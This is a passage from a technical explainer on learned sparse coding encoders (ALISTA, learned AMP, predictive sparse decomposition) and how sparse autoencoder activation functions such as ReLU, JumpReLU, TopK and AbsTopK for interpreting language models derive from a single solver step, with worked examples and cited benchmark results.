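The convergence proof uses a W that depends only on the dictionary, which raises the question of why anyone should train it. Analytic LISTA, or ALISTA, computes the matrix once and learns two numbers per layer, a step size γ(t) and a threshold θ(t):

z(t+1) = h_θ(t)( z(t) + γ(t)W(x − Dz(t)) )

Minimising the largest unwanted inner product is a linear program, and for a big dictionary it is a huge one. The usual substitute minimises the sum of the squared inner products instead, keeping each row's inner product with its own atom at 1. This splits into a separate problem for each row, and a Lagrange multiplier solves it when the atoms span the input space. If dᵢ is atom i, the row is

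wᵢ = (DDᵀ)⁻¹dᵢ / (dᵢᵀ(DDᵀ)⁻¹dᵢ)

The only step that takes much computation is inverting one m by m matrix. The substitute can give a slightly worse guarantee. For the three-atom dictionary, it leaves the second row equal to its atom, (0.8, 0.6), and the largest unwanted inner product is 0.8, compared with 0.714 for the linear program.

With 16 layers, ALISTA trains 32 numbers. *Algorithm Unfolding for Block-sparse and MMV Problems with Reduced Training Overhead* (2022) describes the computed matrix as no worse than learned ones and extends the method to codes whose atoms are active in blocks. Melnyk and Neumayer also report that ALISTA matches LISTA in practice. *Deep Unfolding* describes a version that adds momentum and adapts its settings to each input. Under suitable assumptions, this version's error eventually falls faster than by any fixed factor per layer.

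All this requires the dictionary D to be known and fixed. If training changes D, W has to be recomputed. A matrix computed from D alone also cannot use regularities in the inputs, such as two atoms that never occur together, whereas LISTA's trained matrices can.

### Learned step sizes

Ablin and colleagues (2019), in *Learning step sizes for unfolded sparse coding*, go further and keep ISTA's own matrix. Their network, Step-LISTA, learns one step size α(t) per layer:

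z(t+1) = h_α(t)λ( z(t) + α(t)Dᵀ(x − Dz(t)) )

ISTA's step of 1/L can be improved on because it is chosen to be safe for any change to the code, including changes that involve every atom. If only a few atoms are active, the relevant curvature is the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD restricted to those atoms, which is often much smaller than L. In the three-atom example, L is 2, so the step is 0.5. The curvature for atom 1 alone is 1, so once atom 2 has dropped out, a step of 1 is safe and takes the first weight to its final value of 0.9, while ISTA's step only halves the remaining distance each time. Sparser codes allow larger steps, and Ablin and colleagues found their network competitive with others when the solutions were sparse enough.

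They also proved that if a deep LISTA network converges to the L1 minimiser, its last layers must be ISTA steps with learned step sizes. The threshold in these layers stays at α(t)λ, whereas Chen and colleagues' thresholds go to zero because their theorem concerns convergence to the true code, not the L1 minimiser. Free matrices in the final layers therefore add little to an encoder trained on the L1 objective. They may still help in the first few layers, which are the only layers in an encoder with two or three steps.

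*Loss Function Design for Deep Unfolded Sparse Signal Recovery* (2025) confirmed that the training target matters by training step sizes on both the L1 objective and true codes. Training on the L1 objective gave nearly the same code as ISTA in fewer steps, while training on true codes gave a code that was closer to the truth but did not minimise the objective. Engineers still use such small parameter sets. For example, *Unrolled RF Holographic Imaging* (2026) learns one step size and one threshold per layer and puts them into an existing ISTA program, with the same amount of computation per iteration. But having few parameters does not guarantee robustness, as Ranjan and colleagues showed by testing learned step sizes on shifted data.

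### Deriving the Onsager correction

The corrections so far all feed back the plain residual. Approximate message passing (AMP), which Donoho, Maleki and Montanari introduced for compressed sensing in 2009, changes the residual. It does this because each new code depends on the dictionary, so multiplying that code by the same dictionary produces a predictable error.

Suppose D has independent random entries with mean zero and variance 1/m. Let r(t) be the residual that AMP uses and u(t) = z(t) + Dᵀr(t) the vector that enters the soft thresholding, so that z(t+1) = h(u(t)). The next residual requires Dz(t+1), and its entry at coordinate a is the sum over atoms i of Dₐᵢh(uᵢ). But uᵢ already contains Dₐᵢ, through the term Dₐᵢrₐ in the product Dᵀr. Call the rest of it ũᵢ. Since Dₐᵢ is small,

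h(uᵢ) ≈ h(ũᵢ) + Dₐᵢrₐh′(uᵢ)

and therefore

(Dz(t+1))ₐ ≈ Σᵢ Dₐᵢh(ũᵢ) + rₐ Σᵢ Dₐᵢ²h′(uᵢ)

In the first sum, the dictionary entries multiply numbers that do not depend on them, as if the code had come from unrelated data. The second sum is the predictable error. Dₐᵢ² averages 1/m, and the slope h′ is 1 for active atoms and 0 for the others, so the sum is close to the number of active atoms divided by m. The plain residual x − Dz(t+1) thus contains an echo of the previous residual with a minus sign, and AMP adds it back:

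r(t+1) = x − Dz(t+1) + (‖z(t+1)‖₀/m) r(t)

The last term is the Onsager correction. With 50 active atoms in 250 dimensions, it adds back a fifth of the previous residual. For other shrinkage functions, *AMP-Inspired Deep Networks for Sparse Linear Inverse Problems* (Borgerding, Schniter and Rangan, 2016) replaces the count of active atoms with the sum of the function's slopes.

The correction makes u(t) behave like the true code plus fresh Gaussian noise of variance ‖r(t)‖²/m. Without it, errors from one step carry over into the next and accumulate in a pattern that depends on D. Borgerding and Schniter checked this by comparing the errors with a Gaussian distribution. AMP's errors matched it closely, while ISTA's had heavy tails, with more large errors than a Gaussian would produce.

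AMP sets its threshold from the noise level, using θ(t) = α‖r(t)‖/√m, a fixed multiple of the noise's standard deviation. Each input therefore gets a threshold suited to its own remaining error. Each LISTA threshold is the same for all inputs, and the convergence proof requires it to suit the worst of them. *Learned ISTA with Error-based Thresholding for Adaptive Sparse Coding* (2021) makes LISTA's thresholds depend on the error without adding the Onsager term.

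### Learned message passing

Borgerding and Schniter unrolled AMP in the same way as Gregor and LeCun had unrolled ISTA. Learned AMP replaces Dᵀ with a trained matrix B and learns two scalars per layer, the threshold multiplier α(t) and a scale β(t) for the code:

z(t+1) = β(t) h( z(t) + Br(t) ), with threshold α(t)‖r(t)‖/√m

r(t+1) = x − Dz(t+1) + (β(t)‖z(t+1)‖₀/m) r(t)

In the tied version all layers share one B. The test used a 250 × 500 matrix with independent Gaussian entries, with 10 per cent of atoms active on average and a signal-to-noise ratio of 40 decibels. The target was a normalised squared error of −34 decibels, or 0.04 per cent of the code's squared length. Tied learned AMP reached this target in 7 layers and tied LISTA in 15, while AMP without training took 23 iterations. A layer of either network takes about 250,000 multiplications at this size, so using fewer layers also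 reduces computation. Giving each layer its own matrix improved both networks only slightly.

Learned AMP was compared with plain LISTA, before weight coupling and support selection were introduced. On the same kind of matrix, Chen and colleagues' network with both refinements overtook learned AMP after about ten layers without noise, and earlier with noise. Learned AMP still led in the first layers of the noiseless test, which are the relevant ones for an encoder that can run only a few steps.

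The main weakness of AMP's correction term is its assumption about the matrix D. Borgerding and Schniter repeated their test with a matrix whose condition number, the ratio of its largest to its smallest singular value, was 15. AMP diverged but learned AMP did not, partly because training started B from a regularised pseudo-inverse of D, which evens out the singular values. Chen and colleagues tested higher condition numbers, 30 and 50. Plain LISTA's accuracy stayed stable, while learned AMP's declined and was lower than LISTA's at 50. Chen and colleagues' own network also lost accuracy but remained the most accurate.

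Vector AMP, a later algorithm, works for a matrix with any set of singular values. The matrix must still be large, and its right singular vectors, the directions in code space that the matrix stretches, must be random. The algorithm alternates a linear least-squares estimate with a shrinkage step and applies an Onsager correction after each. Borgerding and colleagues also unrolled and trained vector AMP. When the entries of the code were independent and identically distributed, training produced almost exactly the parameters that the theory prescribes.

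Recent theory covers a wider range of matrices but still assumes they are random. *On Universality of Non-Separable Approximate Message Passing Algorithms* (2025) shows that AMP's predictions hold for independent entries that are not Gaussian and for some matrices with correlated columns. *Approximate Message Passing for general non-Symmetric random matrices* (2025) allows entries with different variances, in which case each coordinate has its own scaling factor instead of sharing one. *Deriving Approximate Message Passing from the Convex Gaussian Min-Max Theorem* (2026) still attributes AMP's speed to its fit to large Gaussian matrices.

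An SAE's dictionary is neither random nor independent of the data, and its atoms may form groups that point in similar directions. The derivation above then fails at the step that replaces Dₐᵢ² with its average. The Onsager correction would often be small anyway. With 50 active latents and activations of 768 numbers, it adds back 6.5 per cent of the previous residual, so leaving it out of the first few steps may make little difference. Residual feedback can run without such an assumption, although its guarantee requires one, so it is the safer starting point for a learned dictionary.

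### Matching the correction to the conditions

The counts in this table are for 16 layers, 500 atoms and 250 dimensions, with one threshold per layer. Each layer has its own matrices, except in learned AMP, which is the tied version and shares them across layers.

| Correction | Trained numbers | Conditions that suit it |
|---|---|---|
| Free W and S (LISTA) | 6 million | Plenty of training data, and new inputs that resemble it |
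| Weight coupling | 2 million | Known dictionary; the encoder must handle combinations of atoms that were rare in training |
| Support selection, added to either of the above | None extra, two set by hand | Active weights well above the noise, L0 roughly known, about ten layers or more |
| Analytic LISTA | 32 | Fixed dictionary with low coherence, little training data |
| Learned step sizes | 16 | The target is the L1 minimiser and the codes are very sparse |
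| Learned AMP | About 125,000 | Dictionary close to a random matrix with independent entries, few layers |
| Vector AMP, untrained | None | Large random matrix with very unequal singular values, noise level and typical code known |

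## Training the encoder and the dictionary

Most of the correction terms above assume a known dictionary. An SAE starts without one, so it has to learn the encoder and dictionary together, even though the best codes and the best atoms depend on each other. It is easier to begin with a fixed dictionary, where the main decision is choosing the encoder's training target.

### The training target

Gregor and LeCun trained LISTA to match codes from a solver. With synthetic data, one can train on the true codes instead. A third option is to train the network to minimise the sparse coding objective directly, which requires no target codes. Sprechmann, Bronstein and Sapiro trained LISTA networks this way in 2012, as Rolfe and LeCun recount in *Discriminative Recurrent Sparse Auto-Encoders* (2013). This is the natural choice for an SAE, because nobody knows the true codes of a language model's activations,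 and solver codes go out of date whenever the dictionary changes.

This choice affects which mistakes training penalizes heavily. Suppose the input is atom 2 of the earlier three-atom dictionary, with atoms (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1), non-negative codes and λ = 0.1. The code (0.7, 0, 0.5) rebuilds this input fairly well from the two wrong atoms.

| Code | Half the squared distance to the best code | Sparse coding objective |
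|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.9, 0), the best code | 0 | 0.095 |
| (0.7, 0, 0.5) | 0.775 | 0.13 |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0.405 | 0.5 |

The wrong pair of atoms is farther from the solver's code than an output of all zeros, but its objective value is only slightly higher than the right pair's. Training an encoder on the objective therefore only weakly favors the right support whenever other atoms reconstruct the input almost as well. This matters for interpretability, where people want to know which atoms are active.

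*Loss Function Design for Deep Unfolded Sparse Signal Recovery* compares supervised training, which uses the true codes, with unsupervised training, which uses the objective. The networks had 120 layers and learned only their step sizes. The codes had 300 entries, a tenth of them active on average, and random matrices compressed them to 210 numbers with some noise. When the networks unrolled ISTA, only the supervised one got closer to the true codes than ISTA itself did. It took large steps for about 20 iterations and small ones afterwards. The L1 minimiser is a fixed point of ISTA at every step size, so this network could end up closer to the true codes only by stopping before it reached the minimiser.

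The results were different for iterative hard thresholding (IHT), which penalises the number of active atoms instead of the code's L1 norm. IHT leaves entries above a threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero. Its objective is not convex, and untrained IHT often stops at a poor local minimum. Supervised and unsupervised training both found better minima and were about equally accurate. But when the test codes had many more active atoms or the noise was much stronger than in training, the supervised network had a far higher error than untrained IHT. The unsupervised network was still more accurate than untrained IHT in most conditions.

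With ISTA, both networks performed well under the same changes. Ranjan and colleagues saw learned ISTA steps fail under a different change, in the size of the active weights, so robustness to one kind of shift may not carry over to another. Neither their tests nor this comparison included learned matrices.

### Sharing weights, choosing a depth and starting values

Rolfe and LeCun used the same matrices at all eleven iterations of their encoder, so extra depth added no parameters. Because each matrix's gradient is summed over all its uses in the network, they divided its learning rate by the number of uses. Lin, Yan and Tran (2025), in *Semi-Unified Sparse Dictionary Learning with Learnable Top-K LISTA and FISTA Encoders*, instead gave each layer its own matrix. With 900 atoms, this raised the number of trained parameters from 1.68 million to 6.54 million.

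Deep networks are also harder to train because the gradient can fade before it reaches the early layers. *Loss Function Design* handles this with incremental training, which starts with one layer and adds the next after a set number of updates.

Adding learned stages to an encoder does not always help. Fujita (2026), in *Accelerating Hierarchical Sparse Predictive Coding with Hybrid Amortized Inference*, trained LISTA-style encoders with shared weights on the sparse coding objective, without targets. The model stacked two dictionaries, so that the second described the codes of the first. On Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and on greyscale photographs, encoders with several learned stages sometimes did worse than those with one. Adding a few ordinary ISTA steps after a one-stage encoder helped on both datasets and on handwritten digits.

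Fujita also compared ways of dividing six steps between learned stages and solver steps on Fashion-MNIST. One learned stage followed by five solver steps gave a test loss of 5.457, while five learned stages followed by one solver step gave 5.474 but took about half the time. The gap is small, though larger than the variation between three training runs. Fujita attributes it to the solver steps using the actual reconstruction error, whereas the learned stages only transform the code again. The main experiments had 256 atoms in the first layer for inputs of 784 or 1,024 numbers, so the dictionary was not overcomplete, and an SAE may need more correction.

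Fujita initialized the encoder's matrices and thresholds to ISTA's values for the initial dictionary. That dictionary was random, so these values contained no information about the data, but the encoder did match the dictionary at the start. The two could stop matching during training, because Fujita did not reset the encoder as the dictionary changed. Malézieux, Moreau and Kowalski (2021), in *Understanding approximate and unrolled dictionary learning for pattern recovery*, prevent this by computing W and S from D at every update. Their encoder therefore always runs ISTA or FISTA steps, and D is the only matrix they train. They add learned step sizes only after the dictionary has converged, because an encoder with too much freedom can give poor results when there is no target.

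### Predictive sparse decomposition

Kavukcuoglu and colleagues had already trained an encoder and a dictionary together in 2008. Their method, predictive sparse decomposition, adds the encoder's prediction f(x) to the sparse coding objective:

‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁ + α‖z − f(x)‖²

Training on each input x has two stages. The first holds the encoder and the dictionary fixed and runs gradient descent on the code z, starting from the encoder's prediction f(x). The second holds z fixed, takes one gradient step on the encoder and the dictionary, and rescales every dictionary atom to length 1. The last term of the loss keeps z near f(x) in the first stage and moves f(x) towards z in the second.

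In the three-atom example, suppose the input is atom 1 and the encoder predicts (0.9, 0.7, 0), as the simple one-step encoder did. With λ = 0.1 and α = 1, the first step of the method gives the code (0.76, 0.42, 0), which becomes the encoder's new target. This target is a compromise between the prediction and (0.95, 0, 0), the best code without the prediction term, and it reduces the false weight on atom 2 from 0.7 to 0.42. If the encoder could match each new target exactly, repeating the procedure would bring its prediction to the best code. A one-step encoder cannot match the targets for every input, and its remaining errors affect the codes that train the dictionary.

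The constant α sets the strength of this influence. At α = 0, the dictionary learns from ordinary sparse codes, and the encoder has no effect on it. As α grows without limit, z has to equal f(x), and the model becomes an autoencoder with a sparsity penalty on its code, which is the basic SAE. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues used α = 1. They report that the autoencoder version was fast and worked well when the code was about as long as the input, but that a finite α gave better features when the dictionary was highly overcomplete. They mention these experiments without printing the results, so this is only weak evidence that a finite α would also give better features in SAEs, which usually have highly overcomplete dictionaries.

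They tested the encoder's accuracy on image patches of 9 × 9 pixels, with 64 atoms. The signal-to-noise ratio between an exact solver's codes and the encoder's predictions was 3.1 decibels, so the squared error was about half the squared length of the exact code. An encoder trained afterwards on the exact codes reached 3.2 decibels. Joint training was therefore almost as accurate, and it took less time overall.

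The encoder was over 100 times faster than the exact solver, and its approximate codes gave better object recognition at the same measured sparsity. On handwritten digits, predictive sparse decomposition had the worst reconstruction error of the methods tested but the best recognition accuracy. On video, fewer weights in the encoder's codes changed between positive, zero and negative from one frame to the next than in the solver's codes. A smooth encoder gives similar codes for similar frames, but when two atoms are alike, a small change in the frame can sharply change the solver's code.

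### The discriminative recurrent sparse autoencoder

Rolfe and LeCun dropped the inner optimisation and trained everything by backpropagation. Their encoder starts from a code of zero and repeats

z(t+1) = max(0, Ex + Sz(t) − b)

where E and S play the roles of LISTA's W and S, and b holds one threshold per latent. One decoder, D, rebuilds the input from the final code. A second decoder predicts the input's class from the same code after rescaling it to length 1. The encoder's matrices are free parameters, independent of D.

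Rolfe and LeCun first trained a model with 400 latents on MNIST using only the sparse coding objective, then added a classification loss and continued training all the matrices. They also limited the length of each row of E to 0.125. Without such a limit, several similar latents can all respond strongly to the same input, overshoot together and then suppress each other, so the code oscillates.

After the second phase, the latents formed two groups at the ends of a continuum. Most were part-units, with atoms that looked like pieces of pen stroke. Their encoder rows pointed in nearly the same direction as their atoms, and their incoming connections through S were close to ISTA's values, so they performed ordinary explaining away. A smaller number were categorical-units, with atoms that looked like whole digits and encoder rows that matched those atoms poorly. They became active later, mostly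 through input from the part-units.

In ISTA, an active atom suppresses others that point in a similar direction, but here the connections from part-units to categorical-units tended to be excitatory when their atoms were similar. The trained matrix S therefore combined evidence for a digit as well as removing duplicate explanations, although Rolfe and LeCun call it the explaining-away matrix. The classification loss probably encouraged this combining of evidence, and an SAE trained only to reconstruct might not develop it.

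### Two gradients for the dictionary

When a network computes its encoder matrices from D, changing an atom affects the loss in two ways. It changes the reconstruction directly, and it also changes the code. Write F(z, D) for the sparse coding objective. The full gradient is

∂F/∂D + (∂z/∂D)ᵀ ∂F/∂z

The decoder-only gradient keeps only the first term and treats the code as a constant. The second term requires backpropagation through every layer of the encoder. An SAE with its own encoder weights has no second term, and neither does Rolfe and LeCun's network, because D does not appear in either encoder.

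If the code minimises F exactly, the second term is zero because a small change in the code leaves F unchanged to first order. For an inexact code, Malézieux and colleagues proved that the error of the decoder-only gradient is at most a constant times the distance between the code and the minimiser. With backpropagation, once the network has found the right support, the gradient's error shrinks with each layer at nearly twice the exponential rate. Tolooshams and Ba (2021) found a similar result in *PUDLE*.

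This advantage depends on the derivative ∂z/∂D, which the network builds up layer by layer. Each layer reduces the error in this derivative by a constant factor when the support is correct. If wrong atoms are active, the reduction can be weaker or absent, and every layer adds new error. Malézieux and colleagues tested this with a random dictionary of 50 atoms in 30 dimensions, where each atom was active with probability 0.3. The derivative became unstable with more iterations for 40 per cent of the 50 inputs they examined. Truncated backpropagation, which goes back through only the last few layers, reduced this instability.

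They also measured how closely each gradient matched the direction of the exact gradient. On patches from a noisy photograph, backpropagation gave a gradient with up to a fifth less error in direction than the decoder-only gradient when the network had at most 50 iterations. With more iterations, its error could be larger than that of the decoder-only gradient.

In synthetic tests with fewer than 50 iterations, backpropagation also recovered the true dictionary better than the decoder-only method, although each update took 1.5 times as long. With more iterations, the decoder-only method did as well and was faster. Neither method needed exact codes to learn good atoms. Forty iterations were enough, even though the loss was still far from its minimum. In a denoising test on a photograph, training with 20 unrolled iterations took 80 seconds, compared with 600 seconds for standard dictionary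 learning, and gave similar image quality.

Those accuracy results use the gradient of the L1 objective as the reference. Tolooshams and Ba, in *Interpretable Unrolled Dictionary Learning Networks*, aim to recover the dictionary that generated the data, and for that goal even an exact L1 code gives a biased gradient because its weights are too small. Suppose the true atoms are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), the dictionary is already correct, and the input contains both atoms with weight 1. With λ = 0.1, the L1 code is (0.944, 0.944), and the missing weight leaves a residual of (0.1, 0.033). A decoder-only gradient update reduces this residual by tilting the correct atoms towards each other.

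Tolooshams and Ba leave the L1 penalty out of the loss during backpropagation but keep the encoder's thresholds. The gradient then includes the effect of changing the atoms on the shrunken code. In the two-atom example, this makes the unwanted gradient about 17 times smaller. Backpropagating the full objective would not help, because with enough layers it gives the same gradient as the decoder-only method. They prove a smaller error bound for the reconstruction-only gradient, but they assume incoherent atoms, very sparse codes and a starting dictionary close to the true one, none of which holds by default in an SAE.

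Fujita chose the decoder-only gradient for the dictionary to save memory and make training more stable. The encoder still received gradients through the solver steps that followed it, so it learned to produce good starting points for those steps.

### Why atoms have unit length

All of these methods control the length of the atoms, because training could otherwise lower the L1 penalty by lengthening the atoms and shrinking their weights. Rolfe and LeCun cap the length at 1, while Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, Fujita, and Lin and colleagues rescale every atom to length 1 after each update. The two rules usually have the same effect on atoms in use, because the L1 penalty pushes their lengths up to the cap.

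Unit length also makes weights comparable. A weight of 2 contributes a vector of length 2 to the reconstruction, whichever atom it belongs to, and λ penalizes contributions of the same length equally. Because the atoms have fixed length, the encoder must be able to adjust the scale of its outputs. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues gave their encoder a trainable gain for each latent, because its tanh function limits outputs to between −1 and 1.

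Rescaling the atoms changes the reconstruction unless the weights change by the inverse factor. The effect is slight after a small gradient step, but it can be larger when a method solves for the whole dictionary at once, as Lin and colleagues do by regularised least squares. Their convergence proof treats the set of unit-length atoms as convex, which it is not. Capping each atom's length at 1 would fit the proof better, because the set of atoms with length at most 1 is convex.

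### Training without learned thresholds

Lin and colleagues removed the thresholds from LISTA altogether. Each layer of their Top-K encoder computes

z(t+1) = T_K( B(t)x + (I − B(t)D)z(t) )

where T_K keeps the K entries of largest magnitude and sets the rest to zero. This is the weight-coupled form with a trained matrix B(t) for each layer. The selected weights keep their full size, so there is no shrinkage, and the user sets the L0 directly instead of adjusting λ. If the input is atom 1 in the three-atom example, a first step with B = Dᵀ and K = 1 gives exactly (1, 0, 0). However, K is the same for every input, so an input that contained two atoms would lose one.

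Lin and colleagues applied the encoder to features from ViT-B/16, a pretrained image network, and used the codes for classification. They first trained the dictionary on reconstruction alone. They then phased in two losses based on the class labels, because the codes can overfit the labels if these losses start before the dictionary has formed. They compared the result with FISTA codes, which used an L1 penalty and no trained encoder.

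| Dataset | Atoms | K | Accuracy with Top-K LISTA | Accuracy with FISTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 520 | 50 | 95.60% | 94.65% |
| CIFAR-100 | 520 | 20 | 86.3% | 85.15% |
| TinyImageNet | 900 | 10 | 88.54% | 88.40% |

Top-K LISTA scored slightly higher than FISTA in each comparison, but its encoder had learned from the class labels and FISTA had not, so the gain may have little to do with removing the learned thresholds. On CIFAR-100, the image network scored 85.11 per cent without any sparse coding. The experiments show that an unrolled encoder can train without learned thresholds, but classification accuracy is not direct evidence that the encoder selects the right atoms.

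## Why sparse autoencoders use a one-step encoder

When SAEs became a popular tool for interpreting language models in 2023, nearly all researchers used an encoder with no correction steps, although LISTA was already thirteen years old and they could have added a few. They have since changed the encoder's activation function several times, but the newer encoders still amount to one step of a solver.

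### A solver stopped after its first step

An SAE encoder has the form of a single LISTA step, h_θ(Wx + Sz), starting from the code z = 0. The inhibition term Sz is therefore zero for any S, so explaining away cannot occur, because no atom is active yet to inhibit the others.

Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, a paper presented at the ICLR 2026 conference, derive the common SAE encoders from this first step. They replace the L1 norm in the sparse coding objective with a general sparsity penalty R(z). Soft thresholding then becomes the proximal operator of R, which takes a vector v and returns the z that minimises

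½‖z − v‖² + λR(z)

If the solver starts from zero with a step size of 1, its first step applies the proximal operator to Dᵀ(x − b_dec). Zhu and colleagues then replace Dᵀ with a matrix W_enc and −Dᵀb_dec with an offset b_enc, both free parameters learned in training. The result is an SAE encoder, which applies the proximal operator to the pre-activations v = W_enc x + b_enc.

The step size of 1 is too large for ISTA's convergence guarantee. With 16,384 atoms of length 1 in 2,304 dimensions, for example, the eigenvalues of DᵀD add up to 16,384 and at most 2,304 of them are non-zero. The largest is therefore at least 7.1, so ISTA would use a step of at most 0.14. This does no harm in practice because training can rescale W_enc. But the derivation explains only the form of the encoder and doesn't show that the code is accurate.

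### Deriving ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK

Each activation function follows from a different choice of R, together with the requirement that no weight is negative.

The encoder's ReLU comes from the L1 norm. The problem splits into a separate problem for each latent, as it did for ISTA, and the best non-negative weight is max(v − λ, 0), which is a ReLU applied to v − λ. The −λ becomes part of the offset learned in training.

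JumpReLU comes from penalising the number of non-zero weights. Each non-zero weight adds λ to the loss regardless of its size, so a latent that is used should take the weight v exactly, giving a total loss of λ. Setting the weight to zero gives a loss of ½v², so the latent stays on when ½v² ≥ λ, or v ≥ √(2λ). JumpReLU returns v unchanged above this threshold and zero below it, which is the first step of iterative hard thresholding for non-negative codes. In a trained SAE, each latent has its own threshold θ, which is equivalent to a separate penalty of θ²/2.

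TopK comes from limiting the code to at most k non-zero weights, with no penalty term. Keeping a positive entry v lowers the objective by ½v² compared with dropping it, so the best code keeps the k largest positive entries unchanged.

The functions give different codes for the pre-activations (1, 0.4, 0.3, −0.6) with λ = 0.1 and k = 2. Only the last row allows negative weights.

| Penalty or limit | Activation function | Code |
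|---|---|---|
| L1 norm, no negative weights | ReLU with offset −0.1 | (0.9, 0.3, 0.2, 0) |
| Count, no negative weights | JumpReLU with threshold 0.45 | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| At most two active, no negative weights | TopK | (1, 0.4, 0, 0) |
| At most two active, either sign | AbsTopK | (1, 0, 0, −0.6) |

All of these functions work on the same pre-activations, so none of them can correct a wrong ranking. Suppose the atoms are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6, 0.53), and the input is the sum of the first two, (1, 1, 0). If the encoder's rows equal the atoms, the pre-activations are 1, 1 and 1.2, so the third atom ranks highest even though it is absent from the input. Raising the threshold removes the two correct atoms before the wrong one. TopK with k = 2 keeps the wrong atom and drops one of the correct ones. Training could find better rows for these three atoms, but no rows cancel all the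 overlaps in an overcomplete dictionary.

### Negative codes

Zhu and colleagues mainly criticize these encoders for not allowing negative weights. Many properties of text have two opposite sides, such as male and female or positive and negative sentiment, and a network might represent both sides along one direction. One atom d could cover both as +d and −d if weights could be negative, but with non-negative weights the SAE needs two atoms that point in opposite directions, or it fails to represent one side.

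Their remedy drops the constraint on sign but still limits the number of active latents to k. The proximal operator then keeps the k entries of largest magnitude, whether positive or negative. Lin and colleagues used this function in every layer of their Top-K LISTA, and Zhu and colleagues call its one-step form AbsTopK. In one of their examples, a single latent is positive on the word "man" and negative on "woman" in otherwise identical sentences.

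*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that the splitting does not come from the one-step encoder. Dorrell studied codes that minimise the L1 objective exactly, still without negative weights, and solved the case of data that vary along a single direction. When λ is small, the best solution has one latent if the data sit at one end of their range more than half the time, and otherwise two latents with opposite atoms. So a feature that is either on or off, and usually off, gets one latent, while a feature that is usually zero but sometimes positive and sometimes negative gets two, however good the encoder is. Dorrell also cites Sun and colleagues (2025), who found such pairs among latents active on 10 to 50 per cent of inputs in SAEs trained on the language model Gemma 2. The pairs disappeared when Sun and colleagues allowed negative weights.

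Zhu and colleagues compared AbsTopK with TopK and JumpReLU on two layers of each of four language models, the largest being Qwen3-4B. AbsTopK had the lowest reconstruction error at most sparsity levels. It also scored best at all eight layers on spurious correlation removal, which tests whether deleting a few latents stops a classifier from using gender to predict a profession. At layer 18 of Qwen3-4B, it scored 0.35, compared with 0.28 for JumpReLU and 0.26 for TopK. On sparse probing, which tests how well a few latents predict a label, AbsTopK was best at six layers and worst at the other two.

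They also used the SAEs to steer models towards refusing harmful requests. One baseline was difference-in-means, a simple method that subtracts the average activation on one set of labelled examples from the average on another. At layer 18 of Qwen3-4B, AbsTopK raised the score on the safety benchmark HarmBench from 17.0 to 81.3, and difference-in-means to 80.6. At the other three layers tested, difference-in-means scored slightly higher. AbsTopK preserved general knowledge as well as difference-in-means or slightly better at all four layers.

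Part of AbsTopK's advantage may come from having more directions to choose from. An AbsTopK encoder with n latents computes the same thing as a TopK encoder with 2n latents in which half are sign-reversed copies of the other half. Zhu and colleagues gave all their SAEs the same number of latents, 16 times the width of the activations, so AbsTopK chose from twice as many directions as TopK. A TopK SAE with twice as many latents would be a useful comparison. AbsTopK also carries a risk for interpretation, because the objective doesn't require the two signs of a latent to have opposite meanings. Training could assign two unrelated features that never occur together to one latent.

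### Shrinkage

The L1 penalty shrinks the weights a ReLU SAE assigns to its atoms, just as it shrinks a solver's. If an input is one atom multiplied by a, the training loss (z − a)² + λz is smallest at z = a − λ/2, so even an encoder that minimizes the loss exactly outputs less than a. The decoder cannot make up the difference because its atoms have fixed length. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) calls this shrinkage the main drawback of the L1 penalty because it harms reconstruction.

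The ReLU adds its own distortion, because the offset that keeps a latent off also lowers its value when it is on. For example, a latent's pre-activation might equal the strength of its feature, except that interference from other features can raise it to 0.3 when the feature is absent. To keep the latent off, the offset has to subtract 0.3. Training can scale up the encoder row and offset together so that a feature of strength 1 gets a weight of 1, but then strength 0.5 gets 0.29 and strength 2 gets 2.43. A JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.3 returns 0.5, 1 and 2 for these strengths.

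The gated SAE, which Senthooran Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced in 2024, separates the two jobs. For each latent, the encoder computes

gate: on if w·x + b_gate > 0

size: max(0, s(w·x) + b_size)

where w is the latent's encoder row and s is a learned positive scale. The latent's weight is the size if the gate is on and zero otherwise. The sparsity penalty applies only to the gate's pre-activations, so it puts no pressure on the sizes.

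A gate that is either on or off has no useful gradient, so it needs its own training signal. An auxiliary loss provides one by measuring how well the gate's positive pre-activations reconstruct the input on their own. Rajamanoharan explained in a forum comment that L1 training seems good enough at teaching an encoder which features are on, even though it shrinks their activations. The gate is therefore trained with L1, and the encoder discards the shrunken values. The auxiliary loss treats the decoder as frozen, which improved performance in the team's tests.

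A gated encoder is equivalent to a JumpReLU because its gate and size share the row w. The gate is on when w·x > −b_gate, which is the same as the size's pre-activation exceeding b_size − s·b_gate. This value is the JumpReLU threshold, provided it is not negative. A JumpReLU SAE learns the threshold directly and penalises the number of active latents. That number jumps when a latent's pre-activation crosses the threshold, so training uses a straight-through estimator, which replaces the true gradient near the jump with an approximate one.

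TopK also avoids shrinkage and lets the user set the L0 directly, as Lin and colleagues' encoder does. Reaching a particular L0 with JumpReLU takes a lot of trial and error, according to *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. All of these changes make the weights of active latents more accurate, but they don't help with overlapping atoms. In the earlier three-atom example, with the atoms as encoder rows and atom 1 as the input, a JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.45 returns (1, 0.8, 0). Atom 1 correctly gets a weight of 1, but atom 2 gets 0.8 when it should get 0.

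### Cost

The first reason to leave out the correction is the computation it requires. For an SAE with 16,384 latents trained on Gemma 2 2B, whose activations have 2,304 numbers, one encoder pass multiplies the activation by a matrix with 2,304 × 16,384 entries, or about 37.7 million. A full inhibition matrix S has 16,384 × 16,384 entries, or about 268 million.

The number of multiplications also depends on how sparse the code is. If 100 latents are active, multiplying S by the code uses only 100 columns of S. Residual feedback rebuilds the input from 100 atoms, which takes few multiplications, and then passes the residual through the encoder matrix again.

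| Operation | Multiplications per activation | Extra matrix entries to train |
|---|---|---|
| One-step encoder | 37.7 million | None |
| Correction with a full S, dense code | 268 million | 268 million |
| Correction with a full S, 100 active latents | 1.6 million | 268 million |
| Residual feedback, 100 active latents | 38.0 million | None, if it reuses the encoder matrix |

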